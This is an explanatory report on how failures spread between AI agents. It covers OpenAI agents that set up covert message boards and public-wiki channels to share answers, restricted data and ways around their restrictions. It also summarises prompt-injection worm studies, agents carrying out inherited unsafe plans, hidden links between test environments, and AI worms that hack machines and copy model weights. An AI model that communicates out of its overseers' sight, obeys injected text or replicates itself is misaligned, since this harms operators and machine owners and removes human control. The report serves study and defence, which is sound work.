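OpenAI's review of its training records supports part of this account. In rare cases, agents had used improvised channels during training, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents think of a message board more readily in July. It suspects that the habit grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration between agents. If so, the models might have been prone to improvising channels even if no board had ever existed.

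Other evidence points the other way. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, although the more serious kinds, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, increased sharply. Training may have taught agents to use such channels more without making them look for one more often. Agents also reacted with surprise when they found the July board, and its founder took seven hours to post a message after discovering that it could write to the service. If anything passed through the weights, it was more likely a tendency than a memory of the earlier board.

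In spring, 22 days passed between the first file that agents are known to have written to the service and the first message, compared with about 20 hours in July. The shorter gap does not prove that training helped, because in July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, on tasks of which at least a fifth may have been impossible. With that many attempts, agents could have quickly reinvented the practice without any help from training.

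A direct test would be to give the same tasks and an empty service to two versions of the model, one saved before 12 May and one saved later, and compare how soon each starts a board. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not run one because their agreed scope excluded the behaviour's origin in training and OpenAI had restricted access to the research model. Transmission through the weights is therefore plausible but unproven, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company that trained the model.

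### The German wiki

Agents also gathered on DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers found them there in late August 2026 while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. Reuters reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident.

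The agents that used public wikis were apparently working on a different kind of test from the July agents. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes a web research benchmark that was supposed to give agents only controlled access to the web. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) instead suggests a test of hacking abilities. Either way, the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, as the July agents did.

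Ars Technica reports 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names that the agents chose themselves, while Fortune (2026) gives the period as about two months. That is about five messages per name, compared with about 50 per agent on the July board. One agent may have used several names, but many agents probably stayed only briefly. If agents could infect each other only while both were running, such short visits would make it hard for an outbreak to last. But a wiki keeps its messages, so agents that arrive later can still read them.

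Two days after its first article, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. They made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Volunteers were still finding new meeting places a day later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

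Agents may have learned of some of these sites from one another, since they left links on the chemistry wiki, but it is just as plausible that they came up with the idea independently. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to build improvised boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have reportedly done so too. Those agents did not go through OpenAI's training runs, so a habit inherited from OpenAI's first board cannot explain every case.

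A public board is also harder to remove than one inside a company. OpenAI could wipe its own package service, but a wiki's owner has to clean up the wiki, and may not know that agents are using it. Until the owner removes the messages, any company's agents can read them if they have web access.

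## Laboratory measurements of spread between AI agents

In 2024, three research teams studied how AI agents can infect one another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, wrote a text called Morris II that email assistants copied into the messages they sent, where other assistants picked it up. They tested it in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, about one message in five infected a new assistant in one version of the test. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, copying almost always worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, in *Agent Smith*, simulated a million agents running the same model and chatting in random pairs. A manipulated image in one agent's memory spread to almost all of them in 27 to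 31 rounds. By their equation, a population a thousand times larger would need about 14 more rounds if every contact succeeded. Lee and Tiwari, in *Prompt Infection*, studied text that copies itself between agents working in a team.

### How often one OpenClaw agent infected another

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, with more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Each new session loads the agent's standing instructions from files that the agent can change. The attack in *AgentWorm* gets an agent to write the infection into those files and then pass it on in shared chats. It can reach the next agent through a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. The researchers combined these three routes with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each of the 45 combinations 50 times, for 2,250 trials. They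 scripted the first infection and left everything after it to the agents.

A trial succeeded if the infection got into the victim's files, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the victim passed the infection on in a routine conversation. All three happened in 63% of trials, but models differed widely:

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Victim passed the infection on |
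|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The last column gives the best estimate of the adoption probability q, because an agent can spread an infection without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the harmful command but still passed the infection on. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers.

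An infected agent could try up to three times, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. First attempts against GLM-5 succeeded 48% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would have raised the total to 86%, but retries raised it to only 56%. Much of GLM-5's resistance seems to have depended on the kind of attack. The marketplace add-on succeeded in 90% of its trials, and each of the other two routes in 39%.

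In the spread model, a success rate of 56% can therefore arise because every agent is susceptible but some resist by luck (low q), or because the attack never works on many of them (low s). Repeated contact eventually infects every agent only in the first case.

The researchers also ran 30 chains of agents for each route, with a limit of five hops per chain. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through the marketplace, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A web page or marketplace add-on is a fixed file, so the fifth agent receives the same text as the first. Direct messages became vaguer and less commanding as each agent rewrote them, whereas a computer worm makes exact copies of itself. Infections would probably travel less far with other models, because the default model in these experiments, MiniMax-M2.5, was the most susceptible of the five.

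In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The infection remained in the agent's files every time, so no agent recovered by itself.

The adoption probability depended on the software around the model. The researchers adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework that loads add-ons only when it needs them and scans them first. With MiniMax-M2.5, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the marketplace route on OpenClaw. A failure can therefore spread more easily in one fleet than in another that runs the same model.

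### From 2,250 trials to 40,000 agents

For its projection of 40,000 OpenClaw instances, with five contacts (c = 5) and 5% clean-up (γ = 0.05) per cycle, *AgentWorm* takes q from the success rates within three attempts, which run from 0.40 to 0.84. One infected agent thus becomes 1 + cq infected agents per cycle, and clean-up leaves a fraction 1 − γ of them. The researchers convert both factors into continuous rates by taking logarithms, which gives:

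R0 = ln(1 + cq) / −ln(1 − γ)

R0 is ln 3 / 0.051, or 21, for q = 0.40 and ln 5.2 / 0.051, or 32, for q = 0.84. The plateau, 1 − 1/R0, is therefore 95 to 97%.

The outbreak stops growing when (1 + cq)(1 − γ) falls to 1. Operators would therefore have to clean at least this fraction of infected agents per cycle:

γ = cq / (1 + cq)

The result is 67% for q = 0.40 and 81% for q = 0.84. Using a different measure of success in the formula does not change the result much. First-attempt rates give 52 to 76%, and the rates at which victims passed the infection on give 73 to 83%.

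The result depends on how quickly operators find new infections. The formula assumes that clean-up also catches agents infected earlier in the same cycle. If a new infection always survived its first cycle, each infected agent would infect 2 to 4.2 others before operators could clean it. The outbreak would then grow even if operators cleaned every older infection.

The projection's weakest assumption is that infected agents keep meeting new agents at random. With 5% clean-up, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and would contact about 100 different agents in that time. If it instead always talked to the same five agents, one of which infected it, it could infect at most four agents that had not already caught the infection, however long it stayed infected. R0 would then be at most about 4 instead of 21 to 32. In a group chat, those four would probably also be in contact with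 one another, which would slow the spread further. Random mixing may be more realistic where many agents read one large public forum.

The contact rate is also unlikely to stay constant. An infected agent spreads the infection only when it replies or acts in a shared channel, so a quiet agent makes few contacts. Whether an outbreak occurs can depend on the number of contacts. In the projection, with an average success rate of 63% and operators cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle, the infection dies out if each agent contacts one other per cycle, but persists with two or more.

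The researchers ran all the agents on one computer with a simulated chat, default settings and no other conversation. They expect the attack to spread more slowly in practice because other messages would distract agents from it, people might notice it, and some owners use stricter settings. No attacks succeeded in their tests when OpenClaw's existing sandboxing setting was turned on.

The projection also gives no doubling time in hours, because a cycle has no fixed length. With MiniMax-M2.5, the infection nears its plateau after seven or eight cycles, which could take an afternoon in a busy chat or months among agents that rarely talk.

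### Tracing infections between personal assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes simulations in which assistants cannot message one another. Each assistant works for one person, has a private memory, and reads or writes files when that person asks. An infected assistant has a harmful idea in its memory, such as a false preference or an instruction to run an attacker's software, and adds it to files it writes later. The next assistant to open such a file may become infected too. A fixed schedule determines which assistant reads or writes which file, and when.

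The main experiment used 36 groups of 3 to 12 assistants. It separately measured how often the files that healthy assistants read were infected and how often those assistants adopted the harmful idea after reading an infected file. A plain infection count combines the two. Healthy assistants that read an infected file adopted the idea in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, only 18 to 55% of the files they read were infected, depending on the model, and many assistants that could have caught the infection never encountered it. Infected assistants did not put the idea into every file they wrote, and Luna and Kimi did so only about half as often as the other two models.

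Some assistants that adopted the harmful idea could not pass it on properly. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants adopted it, but only 71% also kept the instructions for spreading it.

An accidental failure would probably spread at lower rates than these, for two reasons. First, the researchers tuned the text separately for each model, which took between 109 and 4,002 test runs. They stopped tuning a version for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when it was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. Second, infected assistants sent their files through the attacker's server, which restored the full text before the next assistant read it. Without the server, a version for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. These rates were low mainly because infected assistants often left the text out of the files they wrote.

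To measure the spread, the researchers built three larger groups of 30 assistants and ran each group once with each model, which made 12 outbreaks of 51 to 55 time steps. Every outbreak began with three infected files, each held by a different assistant.

The logs recorded which assistants read whose files. The researchers dated an infection to the first step at which an assistant saved the harmful idea to memory or wrote an infected file. They traced it to the last suspect file the assistant had read before then. A file was suspect if an infected assistant had written it or if it was one of the three original files. An AI judge had examined the suspected source in only 24 cases, and 23 of those sources were infected. The other links were inferred from timing alone. If an assistant had read several infected files, the method could pick the wrong one, though this was probably uncommon. About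 90% of the infected assistants, excluding the three starting ones in each run, had not previously read any file that the judge had labelled infected.

| Model | Share of assistants infected | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Median generation interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 10 steps |
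| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 10 steps |

R here is the average number of other assistants that each infected assistant infected. The early values come from only 19 to 30 assistants per model. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4. The values after step 15 are lower because fewer healthy assistants remained and because assistants infected late had less time to infect others.

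The design also helped push R above 1. The researchers drew up schedules that gave every assistant two to six independent files from which it could catch the infection, partly to keep outbreaks from dying out. The experiment therefore cannot show how often an outbreak would take hold in an ordinary office.

The generation interval also depends mostly on the schedule. Assistants usually became infected on their first task or soon afterwards, and the correlation between the time of the first task and the time of infection was 0.96. Doubling the number of tasks per step would probably have shortened the interval, even with the same models.

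The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. The researchers attribute this to how seldom assistants came across infected files. The groups were also too small to show much exponential growth, since going from three infected assistants to 30 takes only 3.3 doublings. With the average early R of 1.66 and ten steps between generations, each doubling would take about 14 steps, and healthy assistants would run short after two or three doublings. The linear growth is therefore weak evidence about how an infection would grow among thousands of assistants.

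### The assistants that infected most of the others

Across the 12 outbreaks, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. This was partly because assistants infected near the end had no time to infect others. Among those infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

The imbalance in how many infections each assistant caused is less extreme than it first looks, because chance alone would produce a good deal of it. If all assistants had been equally infectious and had averaged about 0.9 infections each over the whole run, around 41% would have infected nobody and the top 20% would have caused just over half of the transmissions. The actual figures were 53% and 69%.

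Epidemiologists measure this imbalance with the dispersion parameter k, which is very large if everyone is equally infectious and below 1 if a few cases cause most infections. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. In the outbreaks among AI assistants, k was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. The estimate for Kimi depends heavily on the assistant that infected 19 others. Luna showed no superspreading, and none of its assistants infected more than three others, even though all four models had the same schedules.

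The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files were read by the most others in its outbreak. Among assistants with at least five tasks, well-connected ones were about as likely to become infected as the rest (93% versus 92%), but they infected more others because more assistants read their files. Superspreading makes an outbreak from a single case more likely to die out early, since most cases infect nobody.

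A file can keep spreading the infection long after it is written. In one DeepSeek outbreak, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. It accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, including those passed on by these 14 assistants. In another outbreak, the first assistant to read an infected file resisted it, but three others later opened the same file and were infected. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the 28 infections. OpenAI's agents had a similar problem with their message board, where posts outlasted the agents that wrote them.

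### Agents that inherited an unsafe plan

Both attacks described above used text containing a request to copy it. An accidental failure would have no such request, but it might still spread if one agent continued what another had started. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios such as releasing software, paying refunds and handling patient data.

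In each scenario, a modified Qwen model with weakened safety training investigated the task and took a forbidden action in a simulated environment. The researchers then removed the result of that action and everything after it from the record, so that the action appeared still pending. They gave this unfinished history to another agent as if it were that agent's own work, with a one-word instruction to continue. A log that the agent could not alter recorded whether it carried out the action. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same models an ordinary version of each task and one in which the user directly requested the forbidden action.

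| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that rarely misbehaved on their own often followed a harmful plan that was already under way, and some of these agents refused the same request when it came from a user. The size of this effect is uncertain because each model ran each scenario only once. DeepSeek's behavior changed from safe to harmful in nine scenarios when it inherited the plan, and from harmful to safe in none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Qwen obeyed nearly all the direct requests, so there were few scenarios in which an inherited plan could make its behavior worse.

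Twenty normal tasks are also far too few to measure how often agents start a failure. A model with no failures in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%. Researchers would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

A ready-made next step seems to have contributed more to harm than a long history did. In a further test, the researchers passed on only the first 25, 50 or 75% of the unsafe history. GLM-5.3-flash caused harm in 6 of these 60 runs, all among the 22 in which the shortened history ended with a complete action for it to carry out. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 runs, but it did not recover either. Each run ran out of time or left the task unresolved, so an absence of harm does not show that an agent has rejected the plan. Similarly, in July most of OpenAI's agents on the board joined the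 attack only after another agent had posted a working method.

### Why this is not yet an outbreak

RogueHandoff-20 measures adoption, which is only one step in an outbreak. The researchers prepared the unsafe history and delivered it themselves, and the test ended once the recipient had acted. No recipient passed anything on to a third agent. The test therefore gives a value for q but not for the contact rate or the removal rate.

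For a fleet of identical agents, Wu and colleagues write the reproduction number as R0 = dq, where d is the number of sessions that take over work from one infected session before it recovers or someone stops it. If the measured rates of harm are used as estimates of q, an outbreak can grow when d is above 2.5 for the most resistant model and above 1.05 for the least resistant one. If each session hands its work to one successor, d is 1 and every chain eventually ends. An agent that assigns parts of its work to five helpers could start an outbreak with any of the four models.

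This calculation assumes that a newly infected agent produces histories as persuasive as those from the modified Qwen model, which nobody has tested. The recipients also found the plan in what looked like their own past work. Agents may be more sceptical of a message that plainly comes from someone else, so q could be lower for ordinary messages. However, the log included only completed actions, and an agent that tried and failed, or only recommended the action to others, could still have spread the plan.

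### Hidden paths between test environments

Agents can infect one another only if something connects them. Wu and colleagues therefore examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, taken from 15 public code repositories, and looked for connections that the people running the tests might not know about.

The clearest case was mini-SWE-agent, a tool that runs each test in a separate container, a closed-off environment on a shared computer. By default, its containers shared a network, and a program in one could read newly created text from another. The same attempt failed with Harbor, which gives each session its own network. Inspect, a third tool, disables the network in the container settings it generates.

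Some agents could also communicate through the applications they use. Set-ups for WebArena, a test of web browsing, can let several agents share websites and accounts, so one agent might leave text there for another to find, even if the two run at different times. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, one attempt at a task could overwrite the results of another.

The audit identified possible contacts but did not measure how often agents would use them. No AI model took part in the tests, and the researchers gave the receiving program the address it needed. OpenAI's agents found their shared package service without such help, but only a small minority used it as a message board. The contact rate c depends on how many agents find a path and read what others have left there, so an audit can show where c is zero but cannot measure it elsewhere.

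### Similar adoption, very different reproduction numbers

| | *AgentWorm* | *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Assumed: five random agents per cycle | Set by a simulated schedule of tasks | Supplied by the researchers |
| Adoption | Measured: 55–95% of victims passed the infection on | Measured: 69–100% of readers of an infected file took up the idea | Measured: 40–95% carried out an inherited plan |
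| Removal | Assumed: 5% or 50% per cycle | None | Not measured |
| Longest chain | Five hops, the most allowed | Eight hops | One hop |
| Reproduction number | 21–32, projected | 1.3–2.1, traced early in the outbreaks | None |

The measured adoption rates overlap, although they count different things. The reproduction numbers in the first two studies differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because the number of contacts per agent differs. In the OpenClaw projection, an infected agent reaches about 100 others before someone cleans it. In the groups of 30 assistants, each assistant's files had only about three to five different readers during the run, so the reproduction number could not have been much higher than that even if every file had infected every reader.

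The better estimate for a real fleet depends on how its agents communicate. Personal assistants that exchange a few files resemble the groups of 30, while thousands of agents that read the same channel could come closer to the projection or exceed it.

Removal is even less certain. None of the 90 restarted OpenClaw infections cleared up without help. The 1,473 infected personal assistants also showed no measurable loss of the harmful idea from memory for as long as the researchers followed them, up to 15 steps. If infected agents do not recover by themselves, γ depends entirely on operators. No operator took part in either experiment, so the clean-up rates of 5% and 50% per cycle are assumptions about how operators might behave.

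Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that could fill these gaps. Researchers would let a failure spread through a group of agents as they work, vary the connections, the starting point and the defences, and record what each session read and did next.

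## Worms that carry their own AI model

In the agent outbreaks described so far, only text or an unfinished plan spread. The model stayed where its operator or provider ran it, so someone could in principle switch off every copy. A worm that carries its own model cannot be stopped this way. It breaks into a machine, installs an AI model there and uses the model to work out how to enter the next machine. If a machine is too weak to run the model, the new copy can send its queries to a stronger machine that the worm has already captured.

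The infected unit is therefore a host again, as with Code Red. But Code Red and Slammer each exploited a single flaw, while an AI worm examines each machine and uses whatever bug, weak password or insecure setting it finds there. This raises the susceptible share s, because more machines have some weakness than any particular one. It also lowers the contact rate c, because examining a machine can take hours.

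### Fifteen runs on a network of 33 machines

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a prototype worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* and measured how it spread. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, running many versions of Linux and Windows. They planted at least one weakness on each machine. The worm had no advance information about the network's layout or the weaknesses.

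The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025, meaning one that anybody can download. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and this one fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers withheld the model's name. They gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself because the model made too many mistakes without them.

Each of the 15 runs started with one copy on an attacker's machine and lasted seven days without human help. The worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone and also inspected the machines directly. Over all runs, the attempts went as follows:

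| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Found the planted weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Gained administrator rights | 346 | 44% |
| Started a new copy | 306 | 88% |

About a third of attempts produced a new copy, an average of 20.4 copies per run. Faulty attack code caused most of the failed break-ins, and a later copy often broke into a machine that an earlier one could not.

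In one run, the worm captured 27 machines in five generations, counting the copies started from the attacker's machine as the first. Guan and colleagues present this run as representative, but it reached about a third more machines than the average run.

### A doubling time of a day, or a week

The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to 16 or 17, half the network. That is four doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 30 hours on average. Slammer doubled every 6.2 to 8.5 seconds, roughly 13,000 to 17,000 times as fast.

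That average is a poor guide to a larger outbreak, because the number of captured machines grew linearly at first. At a steady 3.3 machines per day, the worm takes about seven hours to go from one machine to two, but almost two and a half days to go from eight to 16.

The linear growth may result from how the researchers supplied computing power. All 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs, which allowed each run about ten simultaneous requests to the model, no matter how many machines the worm had captured. New copies would have competed for the same capacity, much as Slammer's copies competed for bandwidth. Outside the laboratory, a worm would gain capacity whenever it captured a GPU.

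By a rough calculation, such a worm might double in number every three to seven days. Handling ten simultaneous requests would take 1.7 of the newer GPUs in the pool or 3.3 of the older ones. If computing power limited the worm's speed, each GPU produced one to two new copies per day. The researchers had designated five of the 33 machines as GPU hosts. In a separate test that started with administrator access, the worm got its model running on GPU hosts in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). At those rates, each captured machine would add about 0.1 GPU on average. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, doubling would take about seven weeks even with the newer chips.

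The estimate would understate how fast the worm spreads if its copies spent most of their time waiting for something other than the model, such as a slow scan or a download. Faster chips and more efficient models would also shorten the doubling time, as Guan and colleagues expect.

### Copying a model to another machine

A worm that carries its own AI model must be able to break into a machine and set up a working model there. Earlier research concentrated on setting up the model. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests for the component skills of replication, such as obtaining computing resources and copying model weights. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

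In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai asked 32 models, ten times each, to create a separate working copy of themselves on a machine they already had access to. The model had to move its weights and code, install missing software and start the copy, which then had to answer requests. Eleven models succeeded. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The models did not have to find or exploit a security flaw, so the result gives no estimate of how well they would spread through a network.

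Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added the step of breaking into the target machine. Their team at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up targets that each had one of four types of web application flaw. An agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details and start a copy of a model on the target, along with the agent's own instructions and tools.

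| Model directing the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

Only the two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because their own are not public. An outbreak that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with a Qwen model, and later generations would succeed at most a third of the time. The best success rate among closed models rose from 6% to 81% within about a year, but the 33% rate for a model that fits on one GPU matters more for a worm.

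A successful copy could then attack another machine. The Decoder, a news site, reports that each successful hop to a new machine took the agent about 50 minutes on average. If failed attempts took just as long and a third of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every two hours.

Doubling every two hours is far faster than the spread of the worm on the Toronto team's network, mainly because the Palisade test left out much of what slows a worm down. Each copy had a vulnerable target at hand, and every target could run the model. Two hours is therefore closer to a lower limit on the doubling time with these models than to a forecast.

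### Small models on television boxes

Machines with large GPUs are uncommon, so a worm that could run on cheap household devices could infect many more machines. In a 12 October report for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes, with a doubling time of days.

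A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which is too large for such devices, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

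*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) relays the report's finding that GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. Anthropic's researchers regard this result as an upper bound because the devices required no login on the connection the model used. They also state that they do not yet have a complete rogue replicator.

Another test ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 connected television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If entering an unfamiliar device took 300 requests to the model and each answer had 200 tokens, the boxes would need 43 hours per device, not counting the time the model takes to read its input. A second copy of the model running at the same speed would need another 15 boxes.

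If the next device were identical to the last, the worm could save most of that time by reusing the method that had worked. It would therefore spread faster among boxes of one brand than from one brand to another. A smaller model would also run faster, though today's small models make more mistakes. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of days is plausible, but it depends heavily on how often the worm has to work out a new method.

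### Moving the weights

Slammer fitted into 404 bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 GB if it is stored at four bits per parameter, which is 33 million times as much, and 54 GB at 16 bits. The time to send it depends on the connection:

| Size of the weights | 20 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 GB | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
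| 54 GB | 6 hours | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |

Inside an office network, transferring the model would hardly slow a worm that takes a day or more to double. It would have a much larger effect on a worm that needed only 50 minutes per machine, or on one that spread between homes, where upload speeds are often low. Several transfers over one connection would also slow each other down.

The worm does not always have to send the weights itself. Zhou and Freeman note that a new copy could download them from a public site, although the site's owner could then block the download. The Toronto team's worm would install the model only on machines with a GPU. Its copies elsewhere sent their queries to another machine, so they only had to move the attack code. This arrangement depends on machines with GPUs, which are rare in a typical office but common worldwide. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia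 shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model.

A large transfer or a suddenly busy GPU can also reveal a worm. But backups produce similar volumes of traffic, so alerts based on size alone would raise many false alarms. The prototype left clearer signs: regular check-ins on unusual network ports, new login keys on captured machines, and the same passwords tried on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the prototype no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the worm's reasoning ability to avoid detection.

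If defenders do notice the worm, its slow spread gives them time to respond. With a doubling time of 30 hours, the number of infected machines grows by about three quarters during a response that takes a full day, whereas Slammer infected nearly all vulnerable machines in less than a day.

### How much the test network proves

Every machine on the test network had a weakness, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a program that watches for intrusions. On a better-protected network, a worm would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't infect. The prototype made about 64 attempts per run and produced 20 new copies in a week. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the worm had spent as long on each of the others, it would have produced about two.

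Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this density of weaknesses is artificial, but say they wanted to test whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws. They took the flaws from catalogues of weaknesses that attackers actually use, and they argue that badly maintained machines are common in company networks. They also maintain that their central result, a worm that reasons, copies itself and runs on stolen computing power, does not depend on the model's present limits. These arguments convincingly answer doubts about feasibility, but they do not make the five-day figure a reliable estimate for a real company, where the worm would have to find the weak machines among the strong ones while somebody might be watching.

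Another objection is that the researchers did the hardest engineering by supplying ready-made tools, and the model only filled in the rest. Guan and colleagues consider the tools part of the finding, because an attacker could build them too and a test of the model alone would underestimate the danger. They contrast their result with earlier evaluations that used simpler software around the model. One of these, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that none of 17 models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. The two results are compatible, because the prototype faced no such defences. The largest gap in the evidence is how much active monitoring would slow an AI worm.

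Guan and colleagues also argue that the worm has no single point of failure, since surviving copies can find another GPU and break into cleaned machines again. The 15 runs did not test this, because every copy's requests travelled back through the copies that created it to the attacker's original machine, and then to the shared pool. Disconnecting that one machine would have left every other copy without a model. The separate GPU test shows that the worm can set up a new model, but no run combined this with spreading through the network.

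### Why one patch protects fewer machines

WannaCry depended on a single Windows flaw to enter other machines. If owners patched half of the vulnerable machines, the susceptible share fell by half. An AI worm can enter a machine through any of several weaknesses. If a fraction f₁ of machines has the first weakness, f₂ the second and so on up to f_m, and the weaknesses occur independently, the susceptible share is:

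s = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

Suppose there are ten weaknesses and each affects 10% of machines. A worm that can use only one of them can infect 10% of machines, and a patch for that weakness reduces this to zero if everybody installs it. A worm that can use all ten can infect 65% of machines, and the same patch reduces this only to 61%.

In practice, weaknesses tend to occur together on neglected machines. In the extreme case, the same 10% of machines would have all ten weaknesses. The worm could then enter only those machines, but fixing one weakness would protect none of them. The share of susceptible machines falls substantially only when owners fix most of the weaknesses on a machine.

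Many weaknesses also have no patch. The test network included default passwords, services that required no login, and files that any user could change. The copies could enter some machines only with passwords from other machines, and they shared these passwords with each other. Securing the source of such a password would have protected several machines at once, so some weaknesses on a network matter more than others.

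New flaws increase the share of machines that are susceptible, even as owners repair old ones. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Real attackers were exploiting one of the flaws within ten hours of its disclosure, but half of users typically take weeks or months to install a patch.

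### How AI could change the risk of ordinary worms

AI could also make worms more dangerous by helping people write conventional ones, which carry no model and would spread as fast as WannaCry or Slammer. Halstead and Righetti, who studied this risk, argue that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is the need for what they call an elite exploit, a method of attack that works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine and requires no action by its user. The attack code that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017 was of this kind. Halstead and Righetti and the people they surveyed think developing such an exploit is much harder than any other part of making a worm that destroys or encrypts data.

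A survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute covered cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round, from July 2025 to January 2026. They read an early version of the study and estimated the risk in 2026 under two scenarios. In the baseline, AI did not improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. The default assumption was that developers would release the model weights openly and without safeguards.

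In the AI scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly triple the baseline. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which combines attackers' ability and willingness with the likely damage, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This figure is lower partly because the model counts only the first major attack in a year.

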